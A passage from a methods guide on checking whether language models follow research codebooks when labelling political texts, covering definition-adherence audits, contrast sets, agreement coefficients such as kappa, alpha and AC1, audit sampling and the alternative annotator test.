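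In their simulation, two perfect experts using the codebook that omits violence would label every riot "protest" and agree on all 10,000 documents. The codebook would get a perfect agreement score and still produce the biased estimate. The agreement test detects a gap in the codebook only when coders fill it differently. The political scientist therefore also needs the consensus test and, above all, needs to compare the codebook with her hypothesis, because the hypothesis is what makes violence relevant.

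### Rules that stay with the coding team

Even a detailed codebook may depend on unwritten knowledge. *Home Style* (Hunter, 2021) examines how national leaders present the results of European Union summits at home. Hunter collected 414 speeches by 23 leaders and divided them into 6,012 statements. Coders sorted these into four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit with the EU or other member states, shifting blame onto them, and only describing events.

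The codebook defines each category and gives a list of typical cases and several quoted examples. To test reliability, pairs of coders labelled 920 statements over three rounds, with one coder in each pair working from the original language and the other from an English translation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. After each round, Hunter discussed the results with the coders and adjusted the codebook.

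Independent coders did much worse when they applied the same released codebook. They reached an α of only about 0.43 in a study by Yang and colleagues, cited in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026). Tai and Li suggest that some boundaries between the categories depend on training, discussion or conventions that a reader can't learn from the codebook.

One such boundary concerns statements about the future. One of Hunter's rules classifies a statement that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another requires coders to count credit for future actions as well as past ones. If a prime minister announces that Europe must adopt the plan her government proposed, the statement is descriptive under the first rule but a claim of credit under the second. Hunter's coders could ask him which rule takes priority, but the released text doesn't include the answer. The codebook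 also instructs coders to use their "personal judgement" when a statement contains more than one kind of attribution. Coders who meet after every round can gradually come to judge such statements alike, but outsiders can't see what they worked out.

Unwritten rules may not explain the whole gap between 0.78 and 0.43. The two groups may have differed in care or expertise, and α also depends on which statements they labelled. However, the outsiders may have had some preparation. Nakamura and colleagues report that the coders in a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, probably the same one, first labelled the same 20 texts and reconciled their disagreements. If it is the same study, the outsiders had conventions of their own, but not Hunter's.

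Discussion with coders improves a codebook only if what they decide is written into it. Otherwise the coders agree with each other by using rules that are missing from the instructions the model receives. To avoid this, Nakamura and colleagues had their three human coders work without discussing difficult cases or looking anything up, so that they relied on the same written instructions as the LLMs. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose among the humans and between the humans and the LLMs.

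## Testing whether the model follows the written definition

The political scientist now has a codebook and wants to know whether a model applies it. Scoring the model on ordinary reports won't show this, because the model can often label them correctly without using the definition. For example, a model could correctly label a report of thousands of people marching peacefully on parliament by using only the label name PROTEST, only the definition, or only the codebook's positive example, which describes almost the same event.

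To find out whether the model uses a label's name or its written definition, the researcher has to make the two conflict. She could attach the definition of a protest to the name STRIKE and see whether the model labels a protest march STRIKE, as the definition requires. This tests *definition adherence*, the degree to which a model's labels follow the written definition when it conflicts with other cues.

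### Three political datasets

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of English texts that Halterman and Keith assembled for *Codebook LLMs*, each with a codebook and labels from human coders. CCC covers protests in the United States, BFRS covers political violence in Pakistan, and the Manifesto Project corpus covers the policies in party manifestos.

| | CCC | BFRS | Manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|
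| **Text to label** | News article | Short news report | Sentence |
| **Median length in words** | 437 | 28 | 16 |
| **Classes in the codebook** | 8 | 12 | 142 |
| **Length of the codebook in words** | 608 | 1,614 | 3,910 |

These codebooks make some distinctions that a reader couldn't guess from the label names. In the Manifesto codebook, for example, the label for favourable mentions of welfare excludes education, so a promise of more money for schools belongs under another label.

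### Seven behavioural tests

A *behavioural test* changes a model's input in a controlled way and checks whether the output responds as it should. Halterman and Keith designed seven for codebooks:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass looks like | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I. Legal labels** | Runs the model on ordinary documents | It returns only labels from the codebook | It can't follow basic instructions or recall the list of labels |
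| **II. Definition recovery** | Submits a definition copied from the codebook as the document | It returns the label for that definition | It can't retrieve parts of the codebook |
| **III. Codebook examples** | Submits an example copied from the codebook | It returns the label that the codebook gives | It can't retrieve parts of the codebook |
| **IV. Order** | Reverses or shuffles the entries | All labels stay the same | Labels depend on where an entry stands in the prompt |
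| **V. Exclusion rule** | Adds an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook and a matching phrase to the document | It rejects the label only when both are present | It overlooks exclusions, or irrelevant text distracts it |
| **VI. Generic labels** | Replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | It labels as accurately as before | It relies on the names |
| **VII. Swapped labels** | Gives each definition the name of another class | It returns the name now attached to the fitting definition | It relies on the names over the definitions |

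Tests I to IV need no human labels, so a researcher can use them to choose between models before paying coders. A model can pass Tests II and III by matching identical strings, since the text it labels also appears in the prompt. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will label new reports, but a failure is a good reason to drop it.

Test V is the closest of the seven to the political scientist's problem, because her definition differs from ordinary usage mainly in what it excludes. Halterman and Keith's version adds a note to the codebook that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model is tested on all four combinations, with and without each change. The correct label changes only when the note and the sentence are both present. A model that ignores the codebook's exclusions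 can still get the other three combinations right. A model that drops the label whenever a document mentions elephants can also get three right, failing only when the sentence appears without the note. A document therefore counts as a pass only if the model gets all four right.

Test VI is harder to interpret. If accuracy falls when PROTEST becomes LABEL_1, the model may not have been following the definition. But the definition may also be incomplete, and the name may supply what it leaves out, so a careful human would do worse without the name too. The result also varies between codebooks. Tai and Li replaced the names with codes for Llama-3.3-70B and saw little change on Hunter's codebook for credit and blame. On BFRS, the model did better on the class "Other" with that name than with a code.

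Halterman and Keith ran their tests on BFRS with four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Three of the four did well on Tests I to III, and all four changed some labels when the order of the entries changed. Halterman and Keith ran the last three tests on two of the models, which did poorly on the exclusion rule and lost accuracy when the names were made generic or swapped.

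Removing parts of the codebook lowered Mistral-7B's F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.20 with only the names and one-sentence definitions, and to 0.29 with only the names. The full codebook clearly helped, but adding just the definitions to the names made performance worse. These models are now outdated, as Halterman and Keith expected they soon would be, but the tests work on any model.

### The counterfactual audit

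Test VII produces one score, which counts every label that departs from the new pairing as the same kind of failure. A low score could mean that the model kept to the old names, or that the altered codebook left it choosing almost at random. Mishra and colleagues separate these possibilities in what they call a counterfactual codebook audit:

1. Take a codebook and a set of documents with human labels.
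2. Move every entry to a different label name, so that no entry keeps its own. Each entry's definition, clarifications and examples stay together and unchanged.
3. Have the model label the documents with the rearranged codebook.
4. Sort each answer by the pairing it matches.

Suppose a codebook has three entries, and after the rearrangement STRIKE is defined as a peaceful gathering, RIOT as a work stoppage, and PROTEST as a violent crowd. The model then labels the report of the march on parliament, which the coders had labelled PROTEST. The answer STRIKE counts as *Definition* because it follows the rearranged codebook. PROTEST counts as *Original*, RIOT as *Other*, and any other answer as *Invalid*.

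Mishra and colleagues ran the audit on Mistral-7B with 1,000 documents from each dataset and ten different rearrangements. For Llama-3.3-70B they used 200 documents and one rearrangement. The table gives the share of answers of each kind, in per cent:

| | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B, CCC** | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| **Mistral-7B, BFRS** | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
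| **Mistral-7B, Manifesto** | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, CCC** | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, BFRS** | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, Manifesto** | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.0 |

Both models kept to the original names more often than they followed the definitions. Mistral's Definition scores are close to chance. Picking labels at random would match the rearranged codebook 12.5 per cent of the time on CCC, with eight labels to choose from, 8.3 per cent on BFRS, and 2.0 per cent on the 49 Manifesto labels that Mishra and colleagues kept. Llama was well above chance on CCC and BFRS but never followed the definition in 200 Manifesto sentences. Llama's figures are less certain because results can depend heavily on the rearrangement. Mistral's Definition score on BFRS had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across the ten rearrangements.

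The Other column includes many ordinary mistakes. With the normal codebook, Mistral's weighted F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size) was only 0.64 on CCC, 0.55 on BFRS and 0.42 on Manifesto. Even a model that applied the rearranged codebook exactly as it applied the normal one would therefore score far below 100 per cent in the Definition column.

### Higher accuracy without better adherence

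A researcher whose model scores poorly will usually try to raise its accuracy, and may assume that this also makes the model follow the codebook more closely. Mishra and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human labels of each dataset, which gave six models. They then repeated the audit with the same documents and rearrangements.

After training, all six models were more accurate under the normal codebook. Under the rearranged codebooks, agreement with the original names rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Agreement with the definitions fell for both models on CCC and did not clearly change in three other cases. It rose only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2 points, while agreement with the original names rose by 4.6. Training rewards agreement with the original names because the human labels all use them.

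Another common way to raise accuracy is *retrieval*, in which a program finds the labelled texts most similar to each new document and adds them to the prompt with their labels. Mishra and colleagues added 8 examples for each Manifesto sentence, 10 for CCC and 20 for BFRS. On the test documents, Mistral's weighted F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.55 on Manifesto and from 0.55 to 0.77 on BFRS. The similarity of the examples mattered, because the same number of randomly chosen examples gave scores of only 0.40 on Manifesto and 0.64 on BFRS.

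The model need not have used the codebook any better to make these gains. Mishra and colleagues took the same retrieved examples and gave each document the label most common among them, without any LLM or codebook. This nearest-neighbour vote recovered 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement on Manifesto and BFRS. On BFRS it reached an F1 of 0.76, almost the same as Mistral with the codebook and the examples together. (The gain on CCC was too small and unstable for a meaningful percentage.)

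Examples can also override a change to the codebook. When Mishra and colleagues rearranged all the definitions among the labels but left the old labels on the retrieved examples, Mistral's F1 against the new pairing was below 0.03 on every dataset. When they relabelled the examples to match the new pairing, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. When the codebook is correct, the effect of wrong examples depends on the dataset. In another test, they left the codebook unchanged and swapped two labels on the examples given to Llama-3.3-70B. On BFRS, 79 per cent of the documents that the model had put under either label moved to the other one, compared with only 9 per cent on Manifesto.

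This matters if the political scientist reuses old data. Suppose her examples come from a project that counted riots as protests. If she adds "exclude riots" to the codebook but leaves the examples unchanged, the model may well follow the examples instead of the codebook. She has to relabel them under the new rule.

A more detailed codebook does not guarantee that the model will follow it either. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on coding political events, a task in which the model reads a news text and chooses among 15 labels for what one party did to another. With only the label names, the models averaged a macro-F1 (F1 with every class weighted equally) of 0.46. Short definitions raised the average to 0.57, and examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.63.

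He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the detailed codebook, on a subset of 312 texts. This changed 21 per cent of the labels, although the names and definitions stayed the same. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9 to 62.5 per cent, because about as many labels went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. Reversing the short codebook changed 25.5 per cent of the labels, so the detailed one was slightly more stable. But the detailed codebook gave slightly lower scores when the names were generic (0.52 against 0.57) or swapped (0.08 against 0.11).

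### When keeping the usual meaning is sensible

A codebook that defines ASSASSINATION as a riot looks like a mistake. A human coder would probably ask whether the names had slipped down a row, and one who couldn't ask might well follow the names instead of the definitions. A model that does the same is hard to fault, and no researcher would write such a codebook on purpose. He and colleagues did not give their altered codebooks to human coders, which would show how much of the failure is specific to models.

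The prompts strengthen the objection. A sample prompt from Mishra et al. tells the model to "carefully read the definitions below" but doesn't tell it to prioritize them over the ordinary meanings of the names. The old names can also remain in the definitions. The BFRS definition of a riot begins "A riot is a violent clash", and the audit doesn't change the wording of definitions, so the entry would still begin that way under the name TERRORISM. He et al. acknowledge the same flaw in their own test, where the instructions and some definitions kept the original names. They conclude that their scores with swapped names can't separate the influence of familiar meanings from the effect of contradictory instructions.

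Models can drop a word's usual meaning when the instruction is simple. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, had nine models translate Mandarin sentences after giving a common noun a false meaning, such as saying that the word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the false meaning in 75 per cent of translations, and in 64 per cent even when the rest of the sentence only made sense with the usual one. The rate was 84 per cent when the prompt said to use the false meaning even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin, and 60 per cent when the prompt said to ignore it. In all four model families with a smaller and a larger version, the larger one used the false meaning more often.

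A single redefined noun is much easier to handle than a dozen rearranged entries, so these rates don't carry over to codebooks. But they suggest two improvements to the audit. The prompt should state that the definitions override ordinary usage, and the researcher should remove the old names from the text of the entries. If the model still returns the old names after that, the objection is much weaker.

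A model could also respond to a contradictory codebook by pointing out the contradiction. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave four models deliberately wrong definitions for the sentence-pair task. Under one of these, a hypothesis "contradicts" a premise if it must be true whenever the premise is. GPT-4 declined to label the pairs, but the three smaller models labelled them anyway. Mohammadi and colleagues scored the labels with a correlation coefficient on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Llama-3 fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with wrong ones, so the definitions evidently influenced it. Phi-3 fell only from 0.23 to 0.22, which suggests it hardly used them. GPT-4's response is the most useful to a researcher because it alerts her to the problem before she has thousands of labels. But GPT-4 did not respond this way consistently.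 On hate speech, it labelled the texts despite the wrong definitions, and its score fell from 0.44 to 0.31.

A low Definition score is therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore an ordinary rule such as "exclude riots". Mishra and colleagues similarly note that their audit tests whether a model adopts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn new boundaries for a category. The Original score is more informative. If a model returns the old names for half the documents when the definitions contradict them, its accuracy under the normal codebook does not prove that it used the definitions.

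### Editing the text instead of the codebook

The political scientist can avoid the artificial codebook by leaving her definition alone and changing the reports. A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ in one small respect which, under the codebook, changes the correct label. For her rule against violence, she might write:

- **Protest:** On Saturday two hundred protesters gathered outside parliament to demand the president's resignation. They sang until dusk and then went home.
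- **Not protest:** On Saturday two hundred protesters gathered outside parliament to demand the president's resignation. They smashed its windows until dusk and then went home.

Both texts contain the word "protesters", and both events could be called protests in ordinary usage. Only the requirement that the gathering be peaceful separates them. This conflict will occur in her archive, and a human coder would find nothing odd about it.

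A *contrast set* extends this idea to several small edits of the same text, so that it tests the boundary of the category from more than one side. She could make these further edits to the peaceful version:

| Edit | Correct label | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "two hundred" becomes "twelve" | Not protest | The minimum of 50 people |
| "the president's resignation" becomes "the resignation of France's president" | Not protest | The national government as the target |
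| Add "Police beat several of them" | Protest | The rule that includes gatherings the police attack |
| "protesters" becomes "people" | Protest | Whether the label depends on the word |

He and colleagues give a similar set of sentences to illustrate their coding scheme. In one, a man announces a hunger strike against abuses by the security forces, which should be labeled "threaten". In another he stages it ("protest"), and in a third he ends it after negotiations ("yield"). A classifier that relied only on the words "hunger strike" would give all three the same label.

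*CheckList*, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language models, groups such tests by what should happen to the output. A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with a known answer, such as the plain report of two hundred people singing outside parliament. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing "protesters" with "people". A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction, such as having the crowd start smashing windows, which should lower the probability of "protest". Halterman and Keith's behavioural tests build on this method, and their order test is an invariance test applied to the codebook.

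She should count a pair as correct only if the model labels both texts correctly. A model that always answers "protest" gets half of the texts in her violence pairs right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the pairs right. She also needs a fair number of pairs, because even if the model gets 20 out of 20 right, its true failure rate on similar pairs could be as high as about 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

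A correct pair doesn't prove that the written rule determined the labels, because the model might already exclude riots from what it calls a protest. She can check this, as in the elephant test, by removing "peaceful" and the example of the shop windows from the codebook and running the pairs again. If the model now labels the violent gathering a protest, the rule was responsible for the earlier label. If it still labels the gathering "not protest", its labels suit her purpose for this kind of event, but she has no evidence that it would follow a rule that differs from its usual definition.

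She can also give the model other researchers' definitions. This works on the whole archive and needs no human labels at the start. Switching from ACLED's definition to CAMEO's, which allows violence, should make the model include riots. The two definitions also differ in other ways, so she would have to read a sample of the reports whose labels changed and check whether a difference in the rules explains each change. Casanova and colleagues ran a similar test on toxicity and hate speech. Giving models a dataset's own definition changed 11 per cent of the labels they had assigned from the name alone, and one narrow definition from another dataset changed 23 per cent. This result is more relevant to her than the low scores with swapped names because it shows how models respond when a definition's boundary changes.

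### What is known about newer models

The codebook audits by Halterman and Keith, Mishra and He cover only open-weight models, none larger than 70 billion parameters. There appears to be no published codebook audit of the leading closed models of 2026. Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Wu and colleagues included the much newer GPT-5.5, but their task was translating single redefined words.

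*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered 30 logic questions, some of which redefined a familiar symbol or component. The accuracy rates imply that there were seven such questions, and that Claude and ChatGPT each got six right and Gemini five.

The errors resemble those of the older models. One question defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B". Claude applied the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression by the usual rules. Another question said that a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the reverse of its normal behaviour. Claude rejected the description and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues counted this as an error, though a reader who took the description for a misprint would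 have done the same as Claude.

The seven logic questions show that a capable model can still use a familiar meaning when the prompt states a different one, but they are no measure of how often these models would mislabel a riot. The political scientist will have to run her contrast set on the model she plans to use, and run it again if the provider replaces that model partway through her project.

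## Measuring agreement with human coders

A contrast set tests one rule at a time on texts the political scientist wrote for the purpose, so it doesn't measure how often the model errs on the ordinary reports in her archive. To measure that, she has to compare the model's labels with human labels on a sample of those reports.

Accuracy is a bad summary of this comparison when the category is rare. On the 1,000 reports in the first section's confusion matrix, her model is 93 per cent accurate, but a model that never labels a report "protest" would still be 90 per cent accurate.

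### Three coefficients for one table

Several coefficients correct for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. The best known is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, here 0.93. P_e is the agreement expected if the model and the coders assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they do now. The model labels 7 per cent of reports "protest" and the coders label 10 per cent "protest". By chance, they would both choose "protest" for 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.7 per cent of reports and "not protest" for 0.93 × 0.90 = 83.7 per cent. P_e is therefore 0.844, and κ = 0.086 / 0.156, or about 0.55, which means that agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect.

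*Krippendorff's alpha*, the measure that Hunter used for his coders, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.07. D_e is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's and the coders' combined labels would differ. Of these 2,000 labels, 170 (8.5 per cent) are "protest", so D_e is 2 × 0.085 × 0.915, about 0.156, and α is also about 0.55. The exact formula has a small-sample correction, which makes no difference here. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered categories, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. Kappa uses each coder's own share of "protest" labels and alpha uses the pooled share, so they differ when one coder uses a label much more often than the other. James's description of them as equivalent for two coders is therefore not quite right.

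*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (K − 1)

K is the number of categories and π_k is the pooled share of label k. With two categories, P_e is again 2 × 0.085 × 0.915, about 0.156, which gives an AC1 of 0.92.

So the same number, 0.156, is the expected disagreement in alpha and the expected agreement in AC1. Alpha assumes that coders who ignored the reports would still agree on 84 per cent of them. Gwet reasons that coders agree by chance only when they guess, and the AC1 formula treats lopsided labels as a sign that they seldom guess. The two assumptions move further apart as the category gets rarer.

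| | Her model | A model that never answers "protest" |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw agreement** | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| **Kappa** | 0.55 | 0 |
| **Alpha** | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| **AC1** | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| **Recall** | 0.50 | 0 |

AC1 is the wrong choice for the political scientist, since it gives 0.89 to a model that finds no protests. But kappa is unstable when one category is rare, a problem usually called the kappa paradox. Suppose two coders label 100 reports and each marks two as protests. If they mark the same two, kappa is 1. If they share only one, they still agree on 98 reports, but kappa is 0.49. If they share neither, they agree on 96 and kappa is −0.02. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had two annotators rate extracts of legal reasoning, uses the formula to explain why. When nearly all ratings fall in one category, P_e is close to P_o, so a small change in either changes kappa a lot.

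In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of a system that collects social media comments about AI harms, and they judged most of it correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 in some subsets because one annotator had given every item the same label. The paper treats this as an artefact and cites the high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. The annotators did agree on most items, but someone who gives every item the same label hasn't shown that they can spot an error, and a kappa of 0 reflects this. A sample with more errors could provide that evidence, which a different coefficient can't do.

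The coefficients also don't separate misses from false alarms. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting kappa together with precision and recall for each category. Recall is the first figure to check for a rare category.

### Why the cut-offs are conventions

Researchers often interpret these coefficients with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. The political scientist's model would therefore be in moderate agreement with her coders if she reports kappa and in almost perfect agreement if she reports AC1.

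The scale can mislead even if everyone uses kappa, because kappa depends on how common the category is. Take a classifier that finds 90 per cent of protests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other reports. Its kappa is 0.85 in an archive where half of the reports describe protests, 0.74 where a tenth do and 0.25 where a hundredth do. Its error rates for protests and for other reports are the same in all three archives, but its grade falls from "almost perfect" to "fair". James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted, and that some methodologists want to replace them with benchmarks from repeated coding of the same task. No single threshold suits every purpose, because a count of protests and a regression on votes can tolerate different errors.

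### Drawing the audit sample

The simplest audit sample is a random draw from the archive that she will analyse. Its scores then estimate the model's performance on that archive, with a margin of error that depends on the number of relevant texts. For recall, those are the reports that the coders marked as protests. If there are m of them and the recall is R, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

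R ± 1.96 √(R(1 − R) / m)

In her table, m is 100 and R is 0.50, so the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60. The interval for accuracy, which uses all 1,000 reports, runs only from 0.91 to 0.95. (When m is small or R is close to 0 or 1, the Wilson interval, available in most statistical software, is more reliable.)

She can turn the formula round to plan the sample. Suppose she expects a recall of about 0.80 and wants to know it to within 5 points:

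m = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

She needs 246 protests. If a tenth of the reports describe protests, she would have to label about 2,460 reports. Accepting a margin of 10 points reduces this to about 620. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, a study of LLM labelling in management research, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2025) consider 100 to 200 documents typically enough to evaluate a model. That may be enough to measure overall agreement when the categories are similar in size. But 200 of her reports would contain about 20 protests, and if the model found half of them, the true recall could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70.

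A *stratified* sample instead divides the coders' time between reports the model called protests and reports it didn't. Suppose the model labelled 7,000 of the 100,000 reports in an archive as protests. She draws 250 reports at random from those 7,000 and 250 from the other 93,000. The coders, who don't know which group a report came from, find 179 protests among the first 250 and 13 among the second.

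It would be a bad mistake to add these up and report a recall of 179 / 192, or 0.93. Each report in the first group stands for 28 in the archive, and each in the second stands for 372. She has to reweight:

- Protests that the model found: 7,000 × 179 / 250 ≈ 5,012
- Protests that it missed: 93,000 × 13 / 250 ≈ 4,836
- Recall: 5,012 / (5,012 + 4,836) ≈ 0.51

The interval around this estimate, calculated on the log-odds scale, runs from about 0.38 to 0.64, which is no narrower than a random sample of 500 would give. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 13 missed protests, because one more or one fewer would change the estimated number of misses by 372. The stratified sample does improve the estimate of precision, which now rests on 250 reports instead of about 35. To narrow the interval for recall, she should move labels to the larger group, or divide that group again and sample more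 heavily where misses are likely, such as among reports that mention a crowd. She must still sample the rest, because the estimate can't account for misses in a part she never checks.

### Keeping development and test texts apart

The political scientist will probably try several prompts. If she picks the one with the highest score and reports that score, she overstates the model's performance, because the score is likely to be high partly by chance. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true recall of 0.70 and she tests them on a sample with 50 protests. If their errors were independent, the highest measured recall would be about 0.82 on average. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same reports, so the real inflation is smaller, but still present.

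She therefore needs two sets of texts, a development set and a test set. She can use the development set as often as she likes to revise the codebook, choose examples and compare models. When the prompt is final, she labels the test set and scores the model on it once. If the result disappoints her and she changes the prompt, that set becomes development material and she has to draw a new test set.

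She should also finalize the prompt before she computes the relation between protests and votes. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, point out that labelling is now so cheap that a researcher could keep trying prompts until one gives the result she wants.

### Comparing the model with the coders' own agreement

A kappa of 0.55 looks different if two trained coders reach 0.90 with each other than if they reach 0.60. The coders make mistakes too, and these limit the score that even a perfect model can get. Cheng and colleagues set this out with a simple model of error. Suppose there are two categories, the coders label a share e of the texts wrongly, and their errors have nothing to do with the model's. If the model's true accuracy is A, its observed agreement with the coders is

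A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

The first term covers texts that the model and the coders both label correctly, and the second covers texts that both label incorrectly. If the coders err 10 per cent of the time, a perfect model scores 0.90, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.86. If the model and the coders tend to make the same mistakes, the observed agreement is higher than this formula gives and may exceed the true accuracy. Better coders reduce both problems. Across the tasks that Cheng and colleagues tested, agreement was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among experts than among crowd workers.

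Researchers can account for human agreement by treating the model as another coder. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the LLM to the pool of human annotators and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed group is comparable to alpha for the humans alone. This requires several human labels per text, so a researcher who pays for only one coder can't use it.

### The alternative annotator test

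Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 texts. It compares the model with each coder in turn, using the remaining coders as the standard:

1. Set one coder aside, say coder A. For each text, find the share of the remaining coders who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as A.
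2. Count the text for the model if the model's share is at least as high as A's. Count it for A if A's share is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
3. Average over the texts. This gives ρ_f, the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as A, and ρ_h, the share on which A did at least as well as the model.
4. Use a paired t-test to decide whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. If it is, the model "wins" against A.
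5. Repeat for every coder and correct for running several tests at once.
6. Accept the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the coders.

The quantity ε is an allowance for the money and effort that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Suppose that, on 100 reports, the model does better than a trained coder on 6, worse on 9 and equally well on 85. Then ρ_f is 0.91 and ρ_h is 0.94. The coder was slightly better, but the model wins because the gap of 0.03 is significantly smaller than 0.15. In their experiments, every model they examined failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3. A researcher should therefore fix ε before she sees the results and explain her choice.

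The standard version of the test also fails for rare categories. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 reports, 10 of them about protests, and a model never answers "protest". The model ties with each expert on 90 reports and loses on 10. The gap is 0.10, significantly below the allowance of 0.2, so the test counts the useless model as beating all three experts. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source. Human raters gave the top score 89 per cent of the time, and a small Mistral model passed where stronger models failed because it gave the top score about as often. To correct for this, they weight each text by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In the example, the 10 protest reports then count as much as the other 90 together, the gap grows to 0.50 and the model fails. The political scientist should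 use the weighted version.

The test also assumes that the remaining coders are a fair stand-in for the right answer. Weak coders make it easier to pass, so the researcher should report how well the coders agree with each other. The t-test needs at least 30 texts. A model that passes is an acceptable substitute for one more coder from the same pool, but its labels may still be wrong, and mistakes it shares with the coders count in its favour.

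The original test also requires the same people to label all the texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes the original authors, removes this condition. It repeatedly resamples the texts, draws three human labels for each, replaces one at random with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the replacement doesn't increase disagreement (1 − α) by more than 10 per cent, with allowance for sampling error. If human alpha is 0.70, for instance, it may fall to 0.67. Using alpha also protects against the useless model above, which would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.46.

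Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with one standard prompting technique, and in 95 when each model used the technique that suited it best. Some of that increase may be luck of the kind described above, because the best technique was chosen using the same items as the test. Results depended heavily on the task: all 11 text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasiveness, although they included Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The political scientist therefore can't infer that a model will pass on her protest data from its success on reviews, or even on someone else's protest data. One image dataset had independently established correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as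 accurate as the average human, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### Stability across runs, prompts and versions

All of these scores describe one set of labels, from one run of one prompt on one version of a model. Camuffo and colleagues recommend running the same prompt several times, rewording it, and giving the task to other models. In their demonstrations on business texts, small choices, such as how the prompt was worded or which model was used, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

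Repeating the same run is the easiest check but the least informative. Researchers usually set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks among probable answers, to zero. The model then returns its most probable label nearly every time, whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99. A report at 0.51 therefore looks stable, even though a harmless change in the prompt's wording could change its label. The political scientist should write a few prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, run them all on the development set and count the labels that change. She should also compare the share of reports labeled "protest" under each prompt, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy score, as they did when He and colleagues reversed the codebook.

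Version changes are harder to control because the provider decides when to make them. The researcher can record the exact version and date, keep the raw outputs and rerun the test set after any change. Cheng and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether an open-weight model, which a researcher can store indefinitely, gives results equivalent to a commercial one. In most of their tasks, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B could replace GPT-4o, which matters for anyone who wants to repeat the study after a commercial model is withdrawn.

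Repeated runs can all contain the same error, and a majority vote won't remove it. Suppose a model wrongly labels a particular riot "protest" with probability 0.9 on each run. A majority vote over five runs gives the wrong label with probability 0.99, so voting makes the error more likely. Voting across prompts or models helps only if their errors differ, and models trained on similar text may well all count riots as protests.

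### What researchers do in practice

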